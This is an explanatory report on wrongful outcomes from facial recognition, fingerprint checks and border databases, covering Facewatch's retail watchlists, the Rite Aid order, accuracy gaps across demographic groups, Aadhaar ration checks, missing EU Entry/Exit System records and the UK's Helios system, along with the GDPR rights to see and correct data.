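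A Home Bargains in Chester ejected Ian Clayton, a retired health and safety professional, in February 2026. He called the number on the Facewatch poster and heard a recording that told him to send an email, because the company did not take calls. He had to make a subject access request to learn that somebody had wrongly linked him to a theft. Mihai also had to hand over more personal data to find out what she was accused of, according to Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch. Other shoppers told reporters that the process was opaque, and one described it as "guilty until proven innocent" (Retail Systems, *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft*).

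Long received an apology and a £25 voucher, which he refused. Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO for him.

Facewatch has a decent reason to ask for identification. It holds accusations of crime, which it must not send to a stranger who gives the right name, and it needs a photo to search its database of faces. But someone who has just discovered that the company scans faces without asking may not want to give it a passport. Making a request is even harder for people who have no passport or email address, or who aren't confident writing letters.

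Staff could have settled Rajah's case in the shop. If another employee had compared the picture from the door with the man in front of them, without assuming he was a thief, Sainsbury's could have apologised on the spot and given him his shopping back. Staff could have done this without showing him another customer's picture. But they had no procedure for when they might be wrong, and as far as one can tell, their instructions had no step between the alert and directing a customer to the sign on the wall.

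That would not have helped Long or Clayton, whose faces did match an entry. Neither could prove in the aisle that they hadn't stolen anything weeks before. They needed to see the accusation and have somebody look at the original footage. Until then, a shop could at least have told them the date and place of the alleged theft, which might have been enough for an alibi. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes a woman who at least knew what she was accused of. A Budgens said she had stolen "loads of meat" the week before, when she had not been in that shop for months.

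### Blaming the human

Sainsbury's and Facewatch blamed human error for Rajah's ejection. Facewatch gave the same explanation in the cases of Arnold and Long, as did Foodstuffs' store in Solomon's. They are probably right about the immediate cause. But retailers also cite human checks as the reason the public should trust the system, so a mistake in those checks should count as a failure of the system.

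The distinction between human and technical error also affects who has to act. SmarterArticles reports that Facewatch says it is legally responsible for data across the whole network, and argues that this relieves retailers of a regulatory burden. But the people who confront shoppers work for the retailer. Rajah was sent from the retailer to the supplier and back, and either company could truthfully say that the other was responsible for part of the problem.

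In February 2022 the ICO advised Facewatch in a letter that it had breached data protection law in eight respects, including fairness, how long it kept data and the rights of children, SmarterArticles reports. Facewatch then concentrated on repeat offenders and significant offences, appointed a data protection officer and promised to keep vulnerable people off the list. In March 2023 the regulator closed the case without further action, explaining in *Balancing people's privacy rights with the need to prevent crime* (2023) that it was satisfied the company had a legitimate purpose. It later added that the decision was "not a blanket approval".

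The ICO returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, its advice for small shops. It tells shopkeepers that face recognition has to meet a high standard because it scans everybody. They must consider alternatives, decide case by case who goes on a watchlist, reduce the risk of identifying the wrong person and put up clear signs. The advice is sensible, but none of the six items in its checklist for installing a system covers what to do when a shopper says that the system or the staff have made a mistake.

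Sainsbury's is extending the system from 55 stores to more than 200 by Christmas 2026. It cites a 46% fall in logged incidents, which is large, but some of that fall might have happened anyway if the supermarket started with its worst-affected stores. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Facewatch was also preparing to alert the police within about four seconds of a match. An apology and a voucher would seem even less adequate than they do now if a wrong entry brought a police officer to the shop.

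### What 99.98% accurate means

Facewatch claims that its system is 99.98% accurate, and Sainsbury's repeated the figure after staff removed Arnold. That implies two errors in every 10,000 cases, but the significance of this rate depends greatly on what counts as a case.

| If the rate applies to | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Facewatch's alerts in March 2026 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Face scans on the scale of the New Zealand trial | 225,972,004 | about 45,000 |

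Facewatch's statements, as quoted in the press, do not give the denominator. SmarterArticles describes the figure as a claim about matches, which the company judges itself, and Eastern Eye describes it as accuracy in recognising offenders. Both descriptions suggest that the denominator is alerts. It would be strange for Facewatch to boast of the figure under the other reading, which would mean 45,000 false alerts, about 26 times the total number of alerts in the New Zealand trial.

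The New Zealand system's accuracy depends on whether it is measured per alert or per face scanned. If all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false matches, about 69% of the system's alerts over the seven months were correct. Per face scanned, it was 99.9998% accurate over the same period. As with the scan cars, the share of alerts that are correct is what matters to a person staff have just stopped.

So Facewatch's claim probably amounts to about ten false matches a month, or 120 a year, at the March rate, which would be very good. But no independent body has audited the claim, and even if it is exactly right, it doesn't measure how many innocent people shops confront. The cases of Rajah, Arnold and Long would all count as successes, the first two because the alerts were valid and Long's because the face was his.

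A rough comparison suggests how much the figure could leave out. In New Zealand, staff wrongly approached nine people for 1,208 confirmed matches, or one for every 134. If British staff made mistakes at the same rate with 50,000 alerts a month that Facewatch had already checked, they would wrongly approach about 370 people a month. The shops, watchlists and training are different, so the real number could be much lower or higher. Big Brother Watch heard from 21 people in the year to May 2026, but that is a minimum, since most people thrown out of a shop have never heard of the group.

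Facewatch or the retailers could replace this guesswork by drawing a random sample of alerts each month and having an outsider investigate each one fully, including what the person on the list was accused of and whom the staff approached. Detecting a problem as large as New Zealand's would take a few hundred alerts.

### The order against Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores from at least 2012 until 2020, according to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Customers did not know, and the company told employees not to reveal it. Rite Aid also did not keep proper records of how the system's alerts turned out.

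Rite Aid's watchlist included tens of thousands of people. The company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the pictures were blurry stills or photos from employees' phones. Most entries came with an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their children and turned some away without their medicines. The FTC alleged that Black, Asian and Latino customers and women were especially likely to be treated this way.

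Some of the errors were obvious from the company's own data, even without understanding the algorithm. In one five-day period, a single picture produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores between New York and Seattle. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx had added in May 2020, set off more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99% of them in the Los Angeles area. A rule that suspended any entry with alerts on both coasts in one day would have caught the problem, much as some Dutch cities stop a scan car from fining the same driver repeatedly.

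The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms it had derived from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* also cites the ban in its discussion of biased errors. For any automated biometric security system that Rite Aid might use later, the order set out duties that British shoppers could well have used:

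- The company must give written notice to each person it adds to the system.
- It must also give written notice to anyone it takes action against because of the system.
- It must run a robust complaints procedure.
- It must put up notices where people can read them before the system captures their data.
- It must test the system first, and shut it down if there is reason to believe that its inaccuracies contribute to a risk of harm.

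These duties are largely untested for face recognition, because the ban comes first. Long and Clayton would have benefited most from being notified when they were added to the watchlist, because they could have disputed the accusation before anyone threw them out. That notice is also the hardest to give, because Rite Aid's entries included a name only if the company knew it, and a shop can't write to someone it can't identify. Many people on a watchlist could be notified only when staff next stopped them. Even then, a slip of paper with the date of the alleged theft, a reference number and the address of someone who had to answer would have been more than Rajah, Long or Clayton got.

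## Face and fingerprint checks that reject the right person

When a passport gate stays shut, the traveller knows that something has gone wrong but not what. The camera may have failed to find a face, the software may have mistaken a real face for a mask, or the comparison with the passport photo may have scored below the threshold. Only the last of these is a false non-match, the error that published accuracy figures usually measure.

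### Refusals that accuracy figures leave out

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known independent tests of face recognition. *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk by NIST scientist Grother, describes what happens before two faces are compared. Software finds the face and aligns it, and may also check the picture's quality and whether somebody is trying to fool the camera. A person who fails one of these steps never gets a similarity score, so they aren't counted in the false non-match rate.

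The share of people whom a gate refuses on one attempt is:

refused = a + (1 − a) × m

Here a is the rate at which the system fails to get a usable image, and m is the false non-match rate. Suppose the camera fails to get a usable image of 30 people out of 1,000, and the software then rejects 10 of the other 970. The false non-match rate is about 1%, so the supplier can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, even though the gate has refused 40 of the 1,000 people, or 4%.

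The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested a prototype airport check for members of PreCheck, a programme for pre-approved travellers. The system matched faces well, but the step that decides whether a photo contains a face was right only 88% to 97% of the time, depending partly on skin tone, race, gender and age, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*. In a presentation on earlier DHS tests, Sirotin (2022) also reported more failures to capture a usable image among volunteers with darker skin.

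NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18 million stored photographs. It had no data on how people and cameras interact, so it could not find or report failures to enrol, in which a system can't create a usable record of somebody.

They also noted that a second attempt can usually fix a false non-match. That is true when the person blinked or turned their head. If 4% of attempts failed at random, fewer than two people in 1,000 would fail twice. But if the same 40 people in every 1,000 fail each time because of how their faces look, a second attempt helps none of them and lengthens the queue.

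### Age, sex and origin

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* currently reports the two kinds of matching error separately. It measures false non-matches by comparing medium-quality photos from airport immigration desks with good portraits of the same people, using a threshold that accepts one pair of strangers in 100,000. It measures false matches by comparing good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth.

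The Federation of American Scientists summarises the results as a fairly small variation between groups in false non-matches and a much larger one in false matches. Averaged over the ten best systems, the differences in false matches look like this:

| Groups compared | How many times higher the false match rate is |
|---|---|
| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | about 23 |
| Women and men | about 4.6 |
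| People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | about 2.9 |

The gap can be far wider between narrow groups. With the top system in March 2025, West African women over 65 had 358 times as many false matches as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Ratios this large are noisy because small groups have fewer photos and mislabelled pictures can inflate the count.

The smaller differences matter more to somebody standing at a closed gate. In the 2019 study, false non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. With border photos, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Women and younger people often had higher rates too, but with so many exceptions that Grother and colleagues declined to call this a general rule.

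Much of this comes from photography. NIST's examples are poor lighting on dark skin, overexposure of fair skin, and cameras that nobody adjusts for very tall or short people. An operator can fix all of these without changing the algorithm. The false match figures also affect people with a right to enter, because a landlord who worries that the door will open to strangers may raise the match threshold, and the door will then refuse more tenants.

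### From the test to a busy entrance

NIST's immigration photos are closer to those taken at a real gate than passport portraits are, but conditions at an entrance can be worse. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best system for police mugshots in March 2026 missed a correct match about once in 500 attempts. The same system missed about one in 30 when matching kiosk pictures with visa photos. At an entrance with 3,000 arrivals a day, the first rate would mean six refusals a day and the second would mean 100.

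Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which face recognition should work. His slides give limits of 5 degrees for a head turned sideways, up or down, and 8 degrees for one tilted towards a shoulder. If someone in a wheelchair looks straight ahead with their eyes 30 centimetres below a camera one metre away, their face points about 17 degrees below the camera, which is outside the 5-degree limit.

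Good current software tolerates much more than that. Recent algorithms found Grother's 2004 portrait among photos of 12 million other people, even when he searched with a picture taken in full profile. But a gate may run old software. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 matched them easily. Grother therefore advises operators to require regular updates in their contracts. He says the remaining errors involve very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injury.

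Testing the whole system, with live people and the actual camera, is a better guide to what happens at an entrance. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Civil Rights Implications of FRT* (2024) calls the DHS programme of such tests a promising model, and notes that NIST's tests are voluntary and done in a laboratory. DHS tested the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) airport identity check on more than 1,600 volunteers. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that capture and matching each worked over 99% of the time. The lowest matching rate was 98%, for Black volunteers. MeriTalk reports that in tests of border systems, matching succeeded 98% of the time for people with darker skin and over 99% for people with lighter skin.

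These are good results. But DHS designed the border tests to detect only differences of 5 percentage points or more, so they couldn't reliably distinguish a 1% refusal rate from a 2% one, even though the second group would be refused twice as often.

### People with facial differences

None of these figures covers people with facial differences as a group. In October 2025 the magazine WIRED reported on Autumn Gardiner, who has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the muscles of the face. She had gone to a licence office in Connecticut to change her name after getting married. Staff took one photo after another, and by her account the system kept rejecting them while other people watched, which she found humiliating.

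*Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*, the best available survey, analysed only 60 responses, six of them incomplete. The campaign group Face Equality International conducted it in late 2024 among adults with scars, birthmarks, skin conditions, facial paralysis and other differences. It asked how often various technologies worked for them, whether their condition affected the symmetry or movement of their face, and how visible it was on a scale of one to five.

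| How often it worked | Passport e-gates | Bank and similar secure apps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12% | 14% |
| Occasionally | 23% | 4% |
| Sometimes | 23% | 29% |
| Every time | 27% | 21% |

The percentages cover only people who had tried each technology, and the survey report doesn't give the number who had. There were 60 responses in all, so the 21% can represent at most about 13 people. Face Equality International recruited through its own social media, its members and activists, so people with a bad experience had more reason to take part. Many people without a facial difference also get stuck at e-gates, and without a comparison group the survey can't show how much worse the problem is for those who have one. Face Equality International acknowledges these limits and doesn't claim that its sample is representative.

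The survey's comments are more useful than its percentages. "The technology doesn't give any reason as to why it doesn't work," wrote one respondent, who could only assume that their face was the cause. Others were unsure whether a failure had anything to do with their face. That uncertainty weakens the survey and makes a complaint hard to write. Someone who knows that the gate can't read faces like theirs could complain of discrimination, but someone who thinks it is broken will report a fault, if they report anything.

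Some respondents had trouble with particular instructions, such as one whose eye is partly closed by permanent swelling and whom passport photo booths tell to open it. The group suspects that checks for a live person, such as a request to blink, may cause some of the failures among people whose faces move differently, but it had too few responses to test this. People who described their difference as barely noticeable also had problems, so staff can't tell by looking who will need help.

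### Fingerprints at the ration shop

People refused at a ration shop may go without food. India's Aadhaar system links an identity number to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. The state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint check at these shops, which sell subsidised grain, mainly to stop dealers from recording sales to people who never got the grain.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, evaluated the change in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. A lottery assigned 87 sub-districts to get the new checks first and 45 to serve as a comparison group. The researchers then surveyed households about what they had received. They calculated leakage as the value of the grain the government had supplied minus the value that reached people.

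The checks alone did not reduce leakage. A dealer could still give someone less than the full ration after their fingerprint matched. Collecting food cost the average household slightly more. Beneficiaries who had not registered an Aadhaar number beforehand received 10% less.

That loss came largely from missing paperwork, not from the fingerprint reader. Even a reader that made no errors would not have helped a family whose number was missing from the ration database.

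The government later began using the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Leakage fell a lot, but so did the amount that beneficiaries received. If a dealer had already sold off grain that the records still showed in stock, a smaller delivery could leave customers short. The evidence for this stage is weaker because the change had no randomised comparison group.

The survey was essential for noticing the exclusion because a shop's electronic records show only completed sales, not families who gave up and went home. Even an average over all households can hide the damage. If 20 households in 100 lost a tenth of their food and the rest lost nothing, the average would fall by just 2%.

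The Center for Global Development notes that India's Aadhaar authority required procedures for failed fingerprint checks and offered iris scans and one-time passwords sent to a phone. Studies found that local officials followed these procedures unevenly, and people in Jharkhand appear to have been more likely to go without. LibTech India's *Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (2026) describes continuing exclusion from food, pensions and public employment schemes, made worse by biometric failures and poor handling of complaints.

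A later review by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar discusses Jharkhand alongside a scheme in Andhra Pradesh that turned out better. Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric cards for paying pensions and public-works wages, but it kept paying people who did not have one. After two years, only about half of the payments in the areas with the new system used it. Payments still became faster and less corrupt, without reducing access. The programmes differed in other ways, so the fallback can't explain all of the difference in results, but keeping the old payment route clearly didn't prevent these improvements. The first of the review's five policy suggestions is to build in safeguards.

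### The tenants who kept their key fobs

Residents of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a complex of about 700 rent-regulated flats in Brooklyn, objected to face recognition before their landlord could install it. In 2018 the landlord asked New York State's housing regulator for permission to replace the key fobs at the entrances with face recognition. More than 130 tenants filed an objection in 2019. Most residents were Black, and they argued that the technology was less accurate for people like them. They also did not want the landlord to track when they came and went. The landlord dropped the plan in November 2019.

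Unlike the people in most of the cases so far, the tenants could complain to a public body while the system was still a proposal, because their housing was rent-regulated. They could also point out that their existing keys worked. An office worker or a tenant in an unregulated building may first hear of a face scanner when the old key stops working.

### Other ways through

The fallbacks differ in what they cost the person who needs them.

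| Fallback | Delay | Privacy | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff take the photo by hand | 2 to 3 seconds in the PreCheck prototype | Still a face scan | Little fuss if it works |
| Staffed lane | Depends on the queue and the number of staff | An officer checks the document without needing a new scan | Depends on the officer |
| Card or key fob | Usually seconds | No face data, though the door can log each use | Good if everyone may use one |
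| Code sent to a phone | Depends on the signal | The operator needs a phone number | Poor for people without a phone |
| Iris or fingerprint scan | Another scan | More data about the body | Poor if this fails too |
| Named contact | Depends on whether anyone answers | The person may have to explain a medical condition | Good if the contact can fix the problem for next time |

Only the figure of two to three seconds comes from an operator, and the other entries are judgements. Hardly any operator seems to publish how many people use a fallback or how long they wait, although a gate could easily record both.

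Borders usually offer a staffed lane to people the gates reject. It gets them through, but several people in the facial difference survey dreaded it. One expected the officer to comment on their face or ask what had happened to it, and asked friends to go through the gates after them so the friends could help. Another described long delays at quiet times, when few officers were on duty. Training officers would help with the comments, and letting people choose the staffed lane from the start would spare them a public failure at the gate. DHS says travellers can opt out of face recognition without penalty in uses such as airport check-in, which also helps people who don't want a scan for privacy reasons.

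For a block of flats, a card seems the best fallback. It works when nobody is on duty, and if every tenant has one, using it reveals nothing about a person's face. Someone could lend or lose it, as with any key.

A person still has to correct the bad photo or missing record behind a refusal. One survey respondent could not register with an online health service because the software did not match their face to their identity photo. They could not find a person to help, submitted a support ticket and eventually gave up.

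## Missing exit records at Europe's borders

A traveller whose face is correctly recognised at a border gate can still get into trouble if the database behind the gate has the wrong dates. The European Union's Entry/Exit System (EES) records short visits by people from outside the Schengen area, a group of European countries that have mostly dropped checks at their shared borders. These visitors can normally spend up to 90 days there in any 180-day period. Since the EES came into full operation on 10 April 2026, some travellers have found that it counted days they had spent at home towards this limit.

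### What the system matches and what it counts

*Regulation (EU) 2017/2226 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the law that created the EES, justifies collecting faces and fingerprints as a way to identify people who have no documents and to match a person's exit with their entry more easily. At the first crossing, a kiosk or border staff photograph the visitor's face. Visitors who don't need a visa, such as Britons and Americans, also give four fingerprints. Children under 12 and people who physically cannot give fingerprints are exempt from fingerprinting.

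At later crossings, staff look up the visitor's file by name and passport, then compare the visitor's face with the stored picture or check the fingerprints. If one check fails, they have to try the other. If they find no file, or both checks fail, they can search the whole database using fingerprints, alone or with a facial image, in case the person is registered under another identity.

| Part of the system | Method | Typical error |
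|---|---|---|
| Comparing a face with the stored picture | Learned matching | The gate rejects the right person |
| Searching all files by fingerprint | Biometric matching, learned in many modern systems | Staff miss the existing file and create a second one |
| Counting days | Arithmetic on the recorded dates | A missing date makes the total wrong |
| Flagging overstayers | A fixed rule: no exit by the last permitted day | The system flags somebody who left on time |

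Most of the reported overstay errors belong in the last two rows, so a more accurate face recognition algorithm would not prevent them. The law's definitions focus more on the first two rows. They include a rate for failures to enrol and rates for both kinds of wrong search result, but none for crossings that never reach the database.

### How 23 days could become 165

The novelist Jojo Moyes was on her way home from a five-day trip to France in October 2026 when a border guard at Marseille airport told her she had overstayed. By her count, she had spent 23 days in the Schengen area in six months. *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, Pasola's article for the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that the border system had not correctly logged her exit from Portugal in May. A senior officer warned her that she would face a €10,000 fine and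 a two-year ban if she came back before sorting it out.

The calculation is simple:

days used = days in the last 180 on which the record shows the traveller inside

Moyes's exact dates are not public, so the ones below are invented to fit her total. Days of arrival and departure both count.

| | What the traveller did | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 4 to 21 May, 18 days | Entry on 4 May, no exit |
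| At home | 22 May to 10 October, 142 days | Still inside |
| France | 11 to 15 October, 5 days | Still inside |
| Days used by 15 October | 23 | 165 |

With these dates, the count would reach 90 on 1 August and the system would flag the traveller the next day, while they were at home. By October they would appear to be 75 days over the limit, when they really had 67 days left. Adding the missing exit date would correct the count and remove the flag.

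The law, as consolidated by the European Union (2021) four years later, gives national authorities an automatically generated list of everyone flagged in this way. Visitors must receive a notice about the list when they first register. But Moyes did not learn that the system had classed her as an overstayer until the guard stopped her, about five months after the error.

If France logged Moyes's arrival in October, her record also showed two entries to the Schengen area with no exit between them, which is impossible. Software could mark such a file as incomplete instead of treating the traveller as an overstayer. Moyes would still have needed evidence of when she left Portugal, but the guard would at least have had reason to doubt the record as well as her.

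### Unlogged entries and duplicate files

Dozens of Which? readers had similar stories. One said the system had missed her elderly parents' exits through Bilbao airport, and that they were so frightened they had decided not to travel to Europe again. In early December Rowland (2026) reported in *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers* that more Britons were facing fines and entry bans over wrong records.

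Entry records can go missing too. Another reader took the Channel Tunnel from Folkestone to Calais, and nobody logged the crossing. Officers at the Romania–Serbia border later held the reader for two hours and asked them to explain the missing record.

At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, the automatic gates rejected a man who had visited several times that year. By his account, an immigration officer explained that he had "multiple EES accounts" and that the gates could not determine which one to query. To him, this would have looked just like a false non-match, but better lighting or a second attempt would not have helped, because somebody needed to merge his files.

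The Dutch border police, the Marechaussee, confirm in *Incorrect or missing registration in the Entry/Exit System (EES)* that errors occur, including duplicate files, missing entries and exits, and dates that differ from a person's real movements. They warn that these errors can cause problems at the gates and a wrong count of the days a traveller has left to stay.

Duplicate files might also explain some of the missing exits. If staff record a traveller's entry in one file and the exit in another, the first file shows somebody who never left and the second shows somebody who left without arriving. A failed fingerprint search could cause this, since a successful one should have found the first file. No published figures show how often this happens.

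### What the passport stamp did

Before the EES, an officer stamped a visitor's passport on entry and exit. Visitors could see at once whether the officer had stamped the passport to record the crossing, and could ask for a stamp if it was missing. They could also show the stamp as evidence at any other border. An officer in Marseille could have read a Portuguese exit stamp in a few seconds.

Passport stamps could be illegible or forged, officers sometimes forgot them, and somebody had to add up the days by hand. A database is a sensible way to find people who overstay. But when the EU replaced stamps, it could still have given travellers a receipt, on paper or by email. The law requires border staff to tell visitors how long they may stay, but not to confirm that the database has recorded their exit.

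Visitors had much better protection during the 180-day phase-in before April 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) required officers to keep stamping passports and to ignore the automatic day count and the list of overstayers. It also barred them from deciding against anybody solely because an entry or exit was missing from the EES. These rules lapsed when the phase-in ended. Authorities must still allow for gaps in data from the phase-in for years, but that does not cover Moyes's exit in May, a few weeks after the phase-in ended.

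Visitors can now check their remaining days online. They enter their passport number, the country that issued it and the country they visited, according to *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You* by the travel publisher Frommer's. The tool leaves out stays that began before 10 April 2026, according to *EES missed my exit*, a guide from Past the Hedge, a company that sells travel records. It also shows only the number of days, so visitors have to request the dates separately.

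The tool is useful for people who know about it, but it is harder to check than a stamp. Two days after an 18-day trip with no recorded exit, it would count 20 days, and only a traveller who had counted carefully would notice. After a month the error would be obvious, but by then the traveller might have thrown away the boarding pass.

### Pausing the checks when queues grow

Registering faces and fingerprints takes time, and in the summer of 2026 long queues formed at many airports and some travellers missed their flights. Corry (2026), in *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*, reported in July that the EU had refused requests from airports and airlines to suspend the system, although the EU acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots".

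During the phase-in, border authorities could stop recording altogether at a crossing point if the system failed or the wait became excessive. From April they could pause only the collection of biometrics, for up to six hours at a time. This option lasted 90 days and was automatically extended by 60 days if too few of the existing files contained biometrics. In August, Macdonald (2026) reported in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that authorities were having to switch the system off when too many passengers arrived. Pasola reported in *Entry/Exit System update* that by 10 September airports were no longer officially allowed to pause the checks.

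A lawful pause after April should not have lost anybody's exit, because staff still had to record who left and when. But there are several ways a pause or a breakdown could leave a gap:

- Staff under pressure might switch off more than the law allows and let people through without recording them.
- Airports could fall back on an older system, as Pasola notes, and an exit recorded there might not reach the EES.
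- If the central database fails, staff have to store the data locally and upload it later, and some of it might never arrive.
- Without a face or fingerprints to match, staff might attach an exit to the wrong file.

Nobody has published evidence of which of these, if any, explains Moyes's missing exit, or whether Portuguese staff had paused anything when she left.

The law brings back passport stamps in an emergency, but only if staff can't store the data electronically, even on local equipment. A visitor who leaves during an ordinary pause to ease queues therefore gets no stamp, although records are more likely to go wrong then. Stamping everyone during a pause would add a few seconds per person, which seems reasonable given the trouble a missing exit record can cause later.

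### Getting the record corrected

On paper, the correction procedure is quite generous:

1. The traveller asks the authorities of any member state to correct the record, and they have to reply within 45 days.
2. If those authorities can't check the data themselves, they have seven days to contact the country responsible for the record, which then has 30 days to check it.
3. If the record is wrong, they correct it, take the traveller off the list of overstayers and confirm the correction in writing.
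4. If they refuse, they have to explain why in writing and tell the traveller how to complain or go to court. The traveller can also go to court if they miss the deadline.

The authorities may presume that a person without a proper record has overstayed, but the traveller can rebut this with credible evidence, such as transport tickets or proof of being somewhere else. If the error isn't corrected, the record is also kept longer. Under *Retention and amendment of the data*, a chapter of the European Union's EES law, records are normally kept for three years after an exit, but if the exit is missing, they are kept for five years after the permitted stay ran out.

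The same chapter requires a country's officials to correct another country's entry without delay if they have evidence that it is wrong and can check it alone. In principle, French officials could therefore have fixed the Portuguese record if Moyes had shown them good enough proof in Marseille, but the officer left her to sort it out.

Getting a record corrected is harder in practice than the law suggests. The Marechaussee tells people to apply to the country where they last entered or left, or the first one they plan to visit, although the law lets them apply to any. It asks for a copy of the passport and documents such as boarding passes. It also warns that it may not be able to process corrections immediately, because "not all functionality of the EES is fully available". The number of requests means it may need the full 45 days. The European Commission, by contrast, says the system has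 been fully operational since April, according to EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026). EU guidance refers travellers who want a correction to the national data authorities.

Frommer's reports that Portuguese officials wanted a copy of Moyes's passport certified by a lawyer, along with proof of her exit, such as boarding cards. Officials do need to know who is asking, since someone who really overstayed might use another person's ticket to clear their record. But under the law, a request should contain only the minimum information needed to identify the person, and a lawyer's certificate seems excessive when the Dutch accept an ordinary copy.

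Asking for a correction is free, but Moyes had to hire an immigration lawyer. She could in theory claim compensation afterwards from the country responsible for the damage. The claim would fall under that country's law, and the country would owe her nothing if it could prove that the error was not its fault.

Somebody could also miss a trip because of the wait. A request made on 15 October could lawfully go unanswered until 29 November. People who drive through the Channel Tunnel have no boarding pass to send, and a booking shows only what they planned to do. A dated record of entry into the next country would be better evidence, if they can get one.

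### How many people it affects

Nobody has published a reliable count of missing exits. The "thousands" of British travellers in the Which? headline is an estimate of how many people the error could affect. Euronews' *EES errors could see thousands of travellers incorrectly flagged as overstayers* (2026) repeated it the next day. The dozens of people who contacted Which? are a minimum, because many travellers with a wrong record will not find out until their next trip.

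The list of overstayers can't show the number either, because people who left without a record and people who are still there both appear as entries with no exit. If real overstayers are rare, even a small share of missing exits could fill much of the list with people who left on time. Suppose a million people visit and 5,000 of them overstay. If the system misses one in 200 of the exits made on time, it wrongly flags another 4,975 people, who make up about half the list.

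These numbers are invented, but an EU country could estimate the real ones by checking airline records for a random sample of flagged visitors, or asking their home countries whether they had returned. It would have its own reason to do this, because the EES is partly meant to produce statistics on overstays to guide migration policy, and missing exits would make overstaying look more common than it is.

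### Helios, where staff could not correct the record either

Britain's border had a similar problem, but officials themselves had no working way to report a wrong record. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), published on 25 November, describes what went wrong after the Home Office, the interior ministry, replaced an older border information system with a new watchlist system called Helios in October 2024.

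Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected mistakes in real time. Helios drew on other bodies' records, so staff who used it could not correct them and had to report each mistake to the owner of the original data. The Home Office had not set up a dedicated way to do this. It also told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify whose record was wrong.

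In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the team that had corrected the old system, but that team could no longer change the relevant records. The Home Office later acknowledged that other mistakes may have gone unreported because staff did not know how to report them.

It introduced a temporary reporting system on 25 October 2025, almost 13 months after Helios went live. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 wrong records. Some of these reports were probably a backlog, but the total shows how little the original 87 requests revealed about the number of errors.

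The ICO found that the failings could have led to people being wrongly detained for extra checks or refused entry. It issued a reprimand, which carries no fine, and told the Home Office that the permanent replacement must correct mistakes without delay. Travellers affected by Helios had even less chance than Moyes of fixing the problem themselves.

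## What the law lets people know and challenge

The Entry/Exit System has its own law, with deadlines for correcting a wrong record. Drivers wrongly fined and shoppers thrown out by mistake have to rely on more general laws. In the European Union these are mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, which takes effect in stages.

The GDPR covers almost any use of data about an identifiable person, with or without AI. A face, a number plate and a record of a charging session can all be such data. The AI Act regulates AI systems, and many of its duties apply only to those it classes as high-risk. In the Act, the "deployer" is the operator and the "provider" is the supplier.

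### Notice and a copy of the data

Article 13 of the GDPR requires an operator that collects data directly from people to tell them who it is and what the data are for. If the data come from another source, such as a watchlist entry shared by another shop, Article 14 requires the operator to inform the person, normally within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A shop with only a blurry picture could rely on that exception, so someone could be on its list for a long time without being told.

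Article 15 lets anyone ask an operator whether it holds data about them and get a copy. Rajah used the British version of this right to find out that he was not on Facewatch's list. The right applies whether a person or a machine made the decision, so a driver can ask for the scan car's photographs and a shopper for the watchlist entry. If the data are wrong, Article 16 lets them demand a correction. This is probably the most useful part of the GDPR for most people in these cases, but they first have to know whom to ask.

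People subject to certain automated decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Whether they have this right depends mainly on Article 22.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to some automated decisions. In a ruling on credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2023), set out three conditions, all of which are necessary:

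1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

An operator may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An operator relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. Cities and border authorities usually act under a law, so a driver's or traveller's right to a hearing depends on the safeguards in that law.

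The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including faces and fingerprints that an operator uses to identify people. An automated decision based on such data requires a legal basis in a substantial public interest or the person's explicit consent, which someone probably does not give by walking past a sign at a shop entrance.

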